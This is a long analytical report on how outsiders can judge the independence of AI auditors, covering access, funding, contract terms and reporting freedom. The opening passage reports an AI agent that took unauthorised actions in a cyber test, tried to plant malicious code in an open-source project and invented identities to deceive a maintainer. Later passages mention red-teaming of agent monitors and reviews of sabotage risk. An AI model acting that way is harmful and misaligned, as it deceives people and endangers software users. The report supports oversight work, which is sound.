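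A few weeks before the new model's launch, the institute published awkward results about its predecessor, Mythos 5. In 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, and said this set-up did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations.

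No public evidence shows that Anthropic was punishing the institute. Anthropic gave no reason for its decision. Its pause on some outside cyber testing might explain part of the decision. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations might too, although Ticong points out that the institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and neither side ruled out later access.

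Even on the most charitable reading, Anthropic decided who got access to Mythos 5.1. It gave METR 10 business days and gave the institute none before release. On the day the refusal drew wide attention, Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Semafor also reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. Public funding made the institute financially independent of Anthropic but gave it no right to the model. Anyone judging a government evaluator should therefore check whether it has a legal power to demand access or only a good relationship with the company.

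### Future access as leverage

An auditor that accepts no money from developers can still lose a great deal by offending one. Only a few companies build frontier models. If one of them stops inviting an auditor, the auditor cannot study its unreleased models elsewhere, while the developer can invite another auditor. Both know this when they discuss the wording of a finding, so the developer can exert pressure without making a threat.

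An auditor has more at stake than one engagement. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens (an allowance for running their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's *Updates* list seven reviews, evaluations or tests of Anthropic's models and systems between October 2025 and early November 2026. An organisation that works this regularly with a developer has hired people and made plans expecting to be invited again.

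In its report on rogue deployments, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships had shaped some decisions. It also said it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. A customer or regulator might have wanted such a comparison more than anything else in the report.

Auditors do not always lose access after an unwelcome finding. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and got much deeper access in October. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI has since agreed in principle to another such exercise.

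But a developer could tolerate these findings. In both of its reviews on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, and a company benefits from learning where its monitoring is weak. It would be harder for a developer to accept a finding that a model should not be released at all, weeks before a launch worth billions of dollars. Other auditors will also have noticed that the UK institute lost early access soon after it published bad news. The two events may be unrelated, but an auditor who wonders whether they are linked has the same reason for caution as if they were.

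Disclosure rules such as AEF-1 do not remove this pressure. An auditor hoping for another invitation can truthfully state that the developer exercised no control over it. The auditor could still disclose that hope under the general rule on potential conflicts. But almost every auditor of unreleased models would have to disclose the same thing, so it would not help a reader choose between them, and the auditor would still need the next invitation.

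Making access harder to withdraw would help. A contract could run for several years and list the only grounds for ending it early, and a law could give auditors access by right. Publishing the evidence behind a finding also makes leniency harder to hide. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when auditors explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge who is competent and hard-hitting, and companies find it harder to get away with "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, so this is a standard by which her own side would like to be judged. Her argument still holds, though redactions limit what other scientists can check.

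### Signs of a captured scope

A scope is captured when the developer has drawn it so that the audit is unlikely to find anything serious. No single sign proves capture, and most signs have innocent explanations, but an outsider who sees several should ask the auditor about them.

- The audit covers only the finished model, although the worst risks could arise while the company uses earlier versions internally.
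- The developer chose which training runs, transcripts or tests the auditor would see, and nobody has published the rule it used.
- The auditor tested a bare model, but customers will use an agent. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned, as EconoTimes reported, that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it.
- The auditor had too little time to repeat tests or follow up a surprising result.
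- The audit asks whether the developer's own document is well argued, and the auditor saw little besides that document.
- Employees may speak to the auditor only if the developer has approved them or is told about the conversation.
- The scope is narrower than in the last engagement, and neither party explains why.
- The report lists no refused requests. Perhaps the developer refused nothing, but the auditor may also have asked only for what it expected to get.

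The last sign is easy to overlook because an auditor that wants to stay welcome may stop making difficult requests, and an accurate log will then show perfect cooperation. A reviewer can look for this by asking what the auditor would have examined if it had been free to choose.

### What an honest statement of limits looks like

METR set an early and unusual example by publicly correcting people who overestimated its work. Some had taken its first work on GPT-4 and Claude for audits. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked readers not to consider it to have "audited" either model, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. It explained that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal expectation that its work would inform deployment decisions.

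Later statements are more specific. In their scope note, Jurkovic and colleagues name the single document they relied on and the access they did not have. Apollo Research regards its right to explain the limits of its OpenAI work as essential to the pilot. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and plans to list the questions it could not assess.

A good statement gives a reader enough detail to see which conclusions the limits affect. For an invented audit, it might read like this:

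> The developer chose the training run and told us it was the year's largest, but we did not see a list of runs. We asked for monitoring records from August and September and received only August's. We interviewed eleven employees from a list the developer had approved. We had nine working days, too few to repeat the tests whose results varied most. Our conclusion applies to the version of 3 October and does not cover models the company uses internally.

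A vaguer statement, such as "our assessment was subject to certain limitations on access and time", could appear in any report and would not help readers decide how far to trust it.

The developer's own summary needs the same check. If its system card or press release calls the model "independently assessed" without mentioning the missing September records, the developer is claiming more than the auditor did, and the auditor should be willing to say so publicly.

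## Checking who controls the budget

IEEE judges financial independence by who controls the budget. It designed this test for projects in which one office sets aside a single budget for checking. An AI auditor usually relies on a mix of grants, contracts and free computing, so an outsider has to ask who could cut each source and whether that person would have a reason to.

| Channel | What an outsider can read | What it leaves out |
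|---|---|---|
| Fees for audits | The auditor's accounts or tax return | Who paid, on what terms, and whether the parties are discussing a renewal |
| Free computing | The auditor's policy, and sometimes a note in its audited accounts | Usually the amount, and the developer's right to withdraw it |
| Other business with the developer | Press releases and the annual reports of listed companies | Small contracts, and income from the developer's customers |
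| Investment in the auditor | Company registers and announcements of funding rounds | In the US, most shareholders' names and any special rights they hold |
| Gifts from the developer's employees | The auditor's donation policy and list of donors | Small donors, and where the donors work |
| Grants from foundations that own the developer's shares | The foundation's tax return and grant databases | What the shares are worth today, and grants that pass through another organisation |

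### Fees and other business

Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. An outsider would still want to know the price, the length of the contract and whether Anthropic owes the full fee if it ends the work early.

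*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that AEF-1 includes a condition on contingent compensation, meaning pay that depends on what the auditor finds. A fixed fee satisfies such a condition, but the auditor may still hope for a second contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an assessor can come to rely on regular contracts from one company, and propose replacing assessors after a set period. Renewal talks rarely leave a public record, so it is worth asking the auditor and the developer when the current contract ends and whether they discussed the next one before the report came out.

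Other business is harder to trace. For example, businesses pay Accenture to help them deploy AI, and a count of Anthropic's payments would miss that income. US accounting rules require a listed firm to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but Accenture's revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year, so it might never disclose a contract worth hundreds of millions.

### What tax returns and grant lists reveal

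METR and Transluce are US non-profits, and all but the smallest US charities must file a detailed yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read. The form lists donations separately from fees for services, so readers can see whether an auditor earns fees, but not who pays them. The auditor must report its large donors to the tax authority but may remove their names from the public copy, so readers may be unable to tell whether a gift came from an AI company.

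For many charities, another part of the form shows how much of the past five years' money came from a few large private donors. A high figure is a warning, even though the reader cannot tell who the donors are. Free computing may not appear on the form, which excludes donated services and the free use of equipment from revenue. Audited accounts are more useful for finding it, because US accounting rules require charities to show donated goods and services separately from cash.

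A single year's tax return can mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, presents a fall in income at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research as a sign of fragile funding. Redwood's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million, and its return does not identify the donors who stopped giving. Bookkeeping could explain part of the fall, because a US charity records a firm promise of several years' money in the year the donor makes it, and the following years can then show little income. Averaging several years would give a more reliable measure of an auditor's dependence on one source.

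The funder's tax return is often more useful than the auditor's. A private foundation files a different form, the 990-PF, which lists its investments and names the recipient of each grant. Some auditors also publish their own lists of donations. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, gives the amount and date of every donation of $70,000 or more in *Our funding*. One entry is $22,732,096 in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large grant-making organisation. If the funder's own records contain the same grant, the claim moves from "declared" to "matched".

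*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of them internally. Funding for the outside evaluators came from a small set of recurring sources and was more concentrated than chance would produce. Some evaluators received funding from developers they helped to assess. The study could count only disclosed funding, so it probably understates these ties.

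### METR's donors and free computing

METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets its funding from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its website lists many donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not the amounts they gave.

METR has also tightened its rule on gifts from developers' staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to its *Why donate?*, METR now cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies.

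The words "at the direction of" usefully cover gifts that an employee asks a fund or a relative to make. As worded, the rule still allows gifts from former employees who kept their shares in a developer. It also may not cover an employee's payment into a pooled fund that later decides on its own to support METR, and METR receives money from pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Gifts through every.org, the donation site METR recommends, arrive in batches, so METR may have to trust donors to follow the rule.

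METR accepts free computing from developers, which Gyges counts against its independence. Nobody would expect METR to pay to test a model, but Barnes explained that several companies also gave it continuing free access for research when it was not evaluating anything. That access is closer to a gift, and a developer could withdraw it without interrupting any audit.

Outsiders can only estimate the value of the free computing METR receives from developers. They could multiply the number of test runs in METR's reports by a developer's public prices, but an unreleased model has no public price. METR could solve part of the problem by paying the normal price for public models and publishing the value of what it still receives free.

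METR would probably be hard to pressure by withholding money. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, or roughly $2 million for each of its 35 or so employees. By comparison, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported that its share of an earlier grant from a funding collaborative at the conference organisation TED was about $17 million.

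A commitment is only a promise, so an outsider should ask who made it, how many years it covers and whether the donor can withdraw. If METR's accounts follow the calendar year, its 2026 tax return may not appear until November 2027. METR may also keep some answers private. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed".

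METR's tax returns could partly support its claim to take no money from developers. A return showing little fee income beyond the European contract would suggest that METR does not sell audits, but it could not rule out gifts from a developer.

### Funders who own shares in Anthropic

METR's critics worry more about its donors than about direct payments. Gyges notes that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and that Coefficient Giving funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. He suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes he cannot prove it. If this grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14%.

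In a social media post, Bass (2026) alleged that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. Good Ventures, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up with his wife, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

That conclusion does not follow even if the figures are right, because Anthropic does not decide how Good Ventures spends its money. METR's website does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving as a donor, although its list is incomplete. Readers can check Bass's figure against the foundation's tax returns, though these will lag behind such a fast-rising share price.

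The shares could soften a METR report only if METR depended on grants that rise and fall with Anthropic's value and its staff expected a harsh report to cost them money. There is little evidence that METR depends on such grants, and the critics offer no evidence about what its staff expect. Bass also argues that METR benefits from public alarm about AI. He can therefore explain a mild finding as METR protecting Anthropic and a harsh one as METR profiting from fear, so no finding could count against him.

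*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety organisations that depend on wealth from Anthropic become less able to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if Anthropic is behaving well and nobody acts in bad faith. Funders also decide which organisations survive, so critical ones may disappear without anybody putting pressure on them. This claim is about the whole field, so an outsider cannot test it by reading one auditor's accounts.

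The evidence on SaferAI's independence from Anthropic is mixed. SaferAI scores developers on their safety practices, and its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times but has consistently ranked the company first.

Tallinn also gave METR $548,000 in 2025, including $428,000 in matching funding, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a copy of a grant record. This is the most direct funding from an Anthropic investor to METR for which there is a specific record, and it is less than 1% of what METR raised the next year.

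Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asks readers to imagine the same structure in the oil industry, with charities between the oil companies and the people who check them. He then applies METR's test for conflicts of interest, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". As METR words it, the test covers conflicts of the staff who work on an assessment. Bak-Coleman's best point is that a report could pass without anyone at METR considering METR's donors.

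He also expects people to reply that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This removes most of their personal profit, but a foundation that keeps the shares still has more to give away when the price rises.

METR defends its independence by saying that it has many donors and takes no cash from the companies it assesses. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits it with deliberately moving away from Coefficient Giving, which gave about $1.5 million to METR's predecessor in 2022. Barnes argued that METR needs large donations because it competes with developers for staff, and admitted that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR does fairly well on the engineers' test, since the only support a developer can withdraw is free computing. The donors' shares in developers affect its independence in appearance. METR could answer much of the criticism by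 publishing how much each large donor gives and which of them are known to own shares in a developer.

Auditors may soon find it harder to avoid money linked to the developers they assess. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth but did not name recipients. METR's rule would exclude gifts the co-founders direct while they work at Anthropic, but it might not exclude grants from a foundation they endow and other people run.

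### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

An investor can have more influence than a donor, because shares may carry votes, a board seat or a share of the proceeds if the company is sold. The UK's company register shows the shareholders of most private companies. US state registers generally do not, and the notice that a US start-up files with the SEC after raising money lists the amount and the directors but not the investors. Outsiders usually learn about an investor when the investor or the company announces the investment.

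In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire as part of a $50 million funding round, so a competitor of OpenAI has put money into one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman pointed this out in his second post. He noted that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that Anthropic may have sold its stake.

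AEF-1 treats a competitor's money more leniently than the developer's. Section 2.2 covers control only by the developer under assessment, here OpenAI, so Anthropic could control Goodfire without violating that section. Section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but Goodfire could then continue the assessment. Even this duty would apply only if Goodfire claimed to follow AEF-1.

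American heart doctors have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Bak-Coleman reports that they treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant, and that a panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. A similar rule for AI audits could let Goodfire supply measurements while an assessor who receives no money from either company draws the conclusions.

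OpenAI has also had a financial interest in Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire's owners are not simply trying to please OpenAI. But OpenAI could make another offer, and Anthropic would profit from a sale if it has kept its shares.

Anthropic's stake in Goodfire could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, and hope of being bought by OpenAI could make it gentler. These interests do not cancel out, because a reader cannot tell which one affected a particular finding, so Goodfire should disclose both. AEF-1's general rule on potential conflicts of interest would probably cover takeover talks.

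Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An auditor would have to disclose that a rival developer owns 2% of it, but could decide that it need not mention a donor who provides half its income and owns shares in the developer under assessment.

### A worked example

A hypothetical auditor has an income of $20 million. A developer pays it $1.5 million in fees and gives it computing worth $2 million. The developer's staff donate $4 million, and a foundation that owns shares in the developer provides $6 million. The remaining $6.5 million comes from sources with no connection to the developer.

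| What counts as dependence | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $1.5 million | 7.5% |
| Fees and free computing | $3.5 million | 17.5% |
| Fees, free computing and staff gifts | $7.5 million | 37.5% |
| All of these and the foundation's grant | $13.5 million | 67.5% |

The auditor could put any of these percentages in a press release without lying.

Accountancy's international code of ethics restricts how much of an accounting firm's fees can come from one audit client. For financial years that began on or after 15 December 2022, the threshold is 15% of the firm's total fees if the client is a listed company, bank or similar body. If the client exceeds it for two years running, the firm must tell the people who oversee the client's management, and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm must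 normally give up the client. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years running, and crossing it leads to a review rather than the loss of the client. The UK is stricter about listed companies, and requires a firm to give up the audit if it expects the client to regularly provide more than 10% of its total fees.

The developer provides less than 15% of the hypothetical auditor's income if only fees count, and more than 15% if free computing counts as payment. But accountants measure a client's share of the firm's total fees, not its total income, so if the developer is the auditor's only paying client, its share is 100%. Accountancy's 15% limit also works together with other rules. Accounting firms may not accept more than trivial gifts from a company they audit, so the limit does not have to cover anything like the $4 million in donations.

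No single percentage is right, because different people control each channel. The developer can stop the fees and the computing whenever the contract allows. Its employees decide separately what to give, although many of them own shares and would lose money if a harsh report delayed a release. The foundation's trustees decide on its grant, and the size of their conflict depends on what fraction of the foundation's wealth is in the developer's shares. If it is half, it would be reasonable to count half of the grant, which brings the total to $10.5 million, or 52.5%. The auditor should publish each amount separately so that readers can add them up themselves.

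Savings matter as well. With $10 million in savings, this auditor could replace the developer's $3.5 million a year in fees and computing for nearly three years, long enough to find other support. If it had no savings, it might have to dismiss staff within months of losing the fees alone.

### What an outsider can establish about the budget

Public records can expose false claims. A foundation's tax return can reveal a grant that the auditor did not mention, and an old press release can reveal an investor. Fee income in a non-profit's return would contradict a statement that it never charges for its work. Free computing, gifts from employees and small contracts are much harder to check, and outsiders usually have to rely on the auditor's or the developer's word. They cannot observe renewal talks or hear a remark over lunch that next year's budget is still undecided. Outsiders can therefore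 sometimes show that a developer has influence over an auditor's budget, but they cannot confirm that it has none.

An auditor may lack independence even if a client provides only a small share of its income. Koivula and Tlaie note that Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have easily passed a 15% test. But the Houston partners responsible for Enron had far more to lose than the firm as a whole, because their standing depended on keeping that client. The international code now treats heavy dependence by one partner or one office as a threat to independence, but sets no percentage for it.

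The same thing can happen at an AI auditor of any size. Anthropic's fee is a tiny part of Accenture's revenue, but it may pay for the whole team that Accenture places at Anthropic. An outsider should ask what would happen to the team members if the developer ended the engagement, and whether their employer has promised them other work.

An outsider can ask the auditor for its five largest sources of money, the value of the free computing it gets from each developer, when each commitment ends and who can end it early. An auditor with a confidential donor may have to withhold the donor's name, but it can still give the amount and state whether the donor owns shares in a developer. Some of these questions would become unnecessary if a pooled fund were set up to choose and pay the auditors.

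## Checking whether the auditor is free to report

An auditor that chooses its own questions and has a secure budget may still be unable to tell anyone what it found. Reporting freedom is the auditor's ability to state its findings, including unfavourable ones, to the public or an authority without the developer's consent. The engineering standards offer little guidance on this, because IEEE's verification teams report only to the developers and the project's managers. An AI auditor's reporting freedom depends mostly on its contract.

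### Six terms that can restrict a report

Every term in this table has a legitimate purpose, so a very restrictive contract can look ordinary. The last column shows what an outsider could look for to tell whether a developer has misused the term.

| Term | Legitimate reason | How a developer could abuse it | Trace that abuse might leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | The auditor sees trade secrets, customers' data and security weaknesses | Define "confidential" so broadly that it covers the findings, or the contract itself | The auditor will not describe its own terms |
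| Advance review | The developer can correct mistakes and spot secrets | Argue about wording until the auditor softens it | Differences between drafts, if the auditor publishes them |
| Redaction right | Some details would help attackers or competitors | Remove the evidence for an unfavourable finding | Marked gaps, or a conclusion without visible support |
| Delay | The developer needs time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it | Hold the report back until after a launch or a share sale | A long gap between the last test and publication |
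| Ban on discussing unreleased models | Competitors could learn what the developer is building | Keep a troubling model internal, so that the findings never come out | The report covers only public models, although the auditor saw others |
| Rules on what employees say | A remark may be wrong, private or out of context | Refuse to confirm a statement that is true but embarrassing | The auditor reports the refusal, or the report contains nothing from employees |

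The developer's influence is hardest to detect when it comes through reviewing the report before publication. Readers can see a redaction if the auditor is allowed to mark it, but they can't tell from the report alone that the auditor agreed to soften a sentence.

Delays are easier to check, because an outsider needs only three dates: when testing ended, when the developer received the draft, and when the report came out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Computer security researchers similarly often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The argument for waiting is strong when a finding would help an attacker, but much weaker when the finding is that a model deceives its users more often than the developer has admitted,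 because secrecy then mainly protects the developer. An outsider should ask whether the waiting period has a fixed end and whether it applies to findings that nobody could exploit.

### What OpenAI's printed clauses allow

Contracts between developers and auditors are rarely public, so the excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) are valuable. OpenAI printed them as illustrations and did not state which tester signed which clause. One excerpt allows testers to publish their work as research if the use is not commercial, they disclose no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI first approves the text in writing.

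OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The printed clause does not limit its approval to those grounds, so read literally, it would let OpenAI refuse a report because it disliked a conclusion. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done so. It names reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after its review, but a list of published reports would not include any that it had refused.

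The definition of "confidential" may matter more than the approval requirement. It covers any model that OpenAI has not released when the tester wants to publish, along with the model's outputs and anything the tester learned from using it. Findings about a model therefore generally stop being confidential once OpenAI releases it. But the definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots", so a tester who found a serious fault in an early snapshot might still need permission after OpenAI had released a later one. If OpenAI decided that a model was too dangerous to release, the tester's findings about it would also stay confidential, so the public would hear least about the most worrying models. OpenAI's 2026 pilot with Transluce also bars publication of results about internal-only models.

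In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Most models are out of date by then, so disclosure at that point is more useful to historians than to customers. A further clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what kinds of information it had agreed to withhold, or to fill in the parts of the AEF-1 checklist that concern the contract.

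The excerpts do allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would not obviously cover an auditor who went to a regulator on its own initiative.

### Redaction and attestation in Apollo Research's pilot

The terms Apollo Research announced a year later for its pilot inside OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, are better for readers. Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on the incentives that training gives models and the other on testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model working against its developer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

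The word "simply" leaves OpenAI some room to redact unfavourable findings. Almost any such finding about an unreleased system rests on confidential details, so OpenAI could have both a valid ground for a redaction and a bad motive, and nobody outside could tell. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction protects readers better than the ban on redacting bad news, because it does not depend on proving a motive. If Apollo writes that its main conclusion about monitoring rests on records OpenAI asked it to remove, readers know how much they are taking on trust. An outsider should still ask who has the final say if Apollo thinks a requested redaction is unjustified.

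Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a good reason for this rule, because an engineer may misremember a date or guess at what another team does, and a company does not want errors or speculation presented as findings.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for nine days during training. If Apollo has access to the monitoring records, it can look for the gap and rely on what it finds. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it may not publish the engineer's account.

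The best feature of the arrangement is Apollo's right to report a refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. OpenAI could avoid a reported refusal by answering slowly, so an outsider should ask whether it has a deadline. A worse problem is that asking for an attestation can expose the engineer. OpenAI learns from the request what Apollo has heard, and because OpenAI approves the employees who may talk to Apollo, it could often work out who said it. An engineer who expects this may say nothing, which would leave Apollo with no statement to check and no refusal to report.

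When Apollo's reports appear, readers should look for the number of attestations it requested, received and was refused. Several refusals on one subject would show where to look next. If Apollo made no requests, the documents may have been enough, or employees may have been careful.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

METR described Anthropic's terms for its early 2026 work in an appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In the report under review, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. The two organisations had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked METR's text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR was allowed to tell readers if anything was removed. It rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed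 its training between two models, and reported that it had redacted nothing else.

Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR said that the two sides were still trying out the process, and that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The METR staff's October review was still subject to a veto.

A veto makes careful redaction rules much less valuable, because a developer that is not allowed to delete a paragraph can still block the whole report. The veto also gives the developer a strong position in any argument over wording, even if neither side mentions it.

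Another of METR's terms partly made up for this. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way, so outsiders would have known to ask why if it had never appeared. By contrast, companies could withdraw silently from METR's study of rogue deployments, so readers cannot tell whether any did.

Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators better terms, but it can still redact proprietary material, which is about as broad a category as "confidential information" in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo.

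### When the auditor has read the missing passages

Readers of a redacted report normally have to trust the developer about what it took out. METR could do better with the Opus 4.6 risk report, because Anthropic gave it the complete text. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, and METR considered four questions about them:

- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
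- Did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- Did the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Did any of the missing material affect METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR found these labels appropriate on the whole, but noted that one of the first four passages contained only commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property, and it would have added operational security as a reason for the fifth. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

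No ordinary reader could have checked any of this. Because METR reviewed the redactions, Anthropic's claim that they were legitimate counts as "matched" rather than "declared". It is stronger than most matched claims because METR had read both the redacted and unredacted versions. It still falls short of "inspected" because METR had no legal power to demand anything and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

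An auditor in this position can also get more information published. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the text before and after redaction and asked it to comment publicly on the changes. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed about the differences between its models, because METR's conclusions partly depended on that material. Anthropic then added a description of the evidence it had shared. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that Anthropic had not altered other passages without saying so.

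This check covers only what the developer wrote and then removed. In its March review, METR said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave other information out of the report altogether. A developer that expects an auditor to compare the two versions could keep an awkward fact out of the first draft and have nothing to redact. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking its own questions. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen in 2026, and in 2025 it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that its 2025 review depended on.

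A developer's private answers can also lead an auditor to soften or drop a criticism. METR originally rated as significant a gap in the Opus 4.6 report about whether Anthropic's training rewarded models for seeking power. It lowered the rating to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results. METR disclosed this, along with the fact that Anthropic's automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments, though METR was reassured by a basic human check of those environments. Readers can see that METR changed its mind and roughly why, but they cannot check whether the new evidence justified the change.

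METR handled advance review unusually well. It sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and on 3 March Anthropic sent back a revised risk report that addressed some of the criticisms. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review, along with one that private correspondence had already resolved. Sharing the draft led Anthropic to improve its report, but someone who read only the final review would have thought the original report was better than it was. METR published both versions of its review, and METR (2026) recommends the earlier one because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Any auditor could do the same, and an outsider who can read only a final version should ask how many criticisms the auditor dropped and why.

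### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on people inside the developer who will tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR.

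Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

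In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no details of what any of the researchers had done.

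An outsider cannot decide between these accounts. The former employees and OpenAI each have an interest in their own version. OpenAI may have sound reasons not to discuss individual staff in public, but without details nobody can test its general accusation. Korbak has offered no document to support his account of a private conversation. Even if his account is accurate, the objection could still have concerned a real breach, such as sharing material without permission.

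Later events provide only limited evidence. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it did not end that relationship. It gave its embedded assessors much narrower access than Altman had promised, as feared in the letter, but no public evidence connects this with the dismissals.

The case matters for reporting freedom whichever account is right. Korbak's official role required him to talk to the auditor. An engineer without one will have seen that he lost his job and that he blames his contact with METR, but cannot find out what, if anything, he did wrong. The safest course for that engineer is to tell auditors as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an auditor and stating that no one will lose their job for following them.

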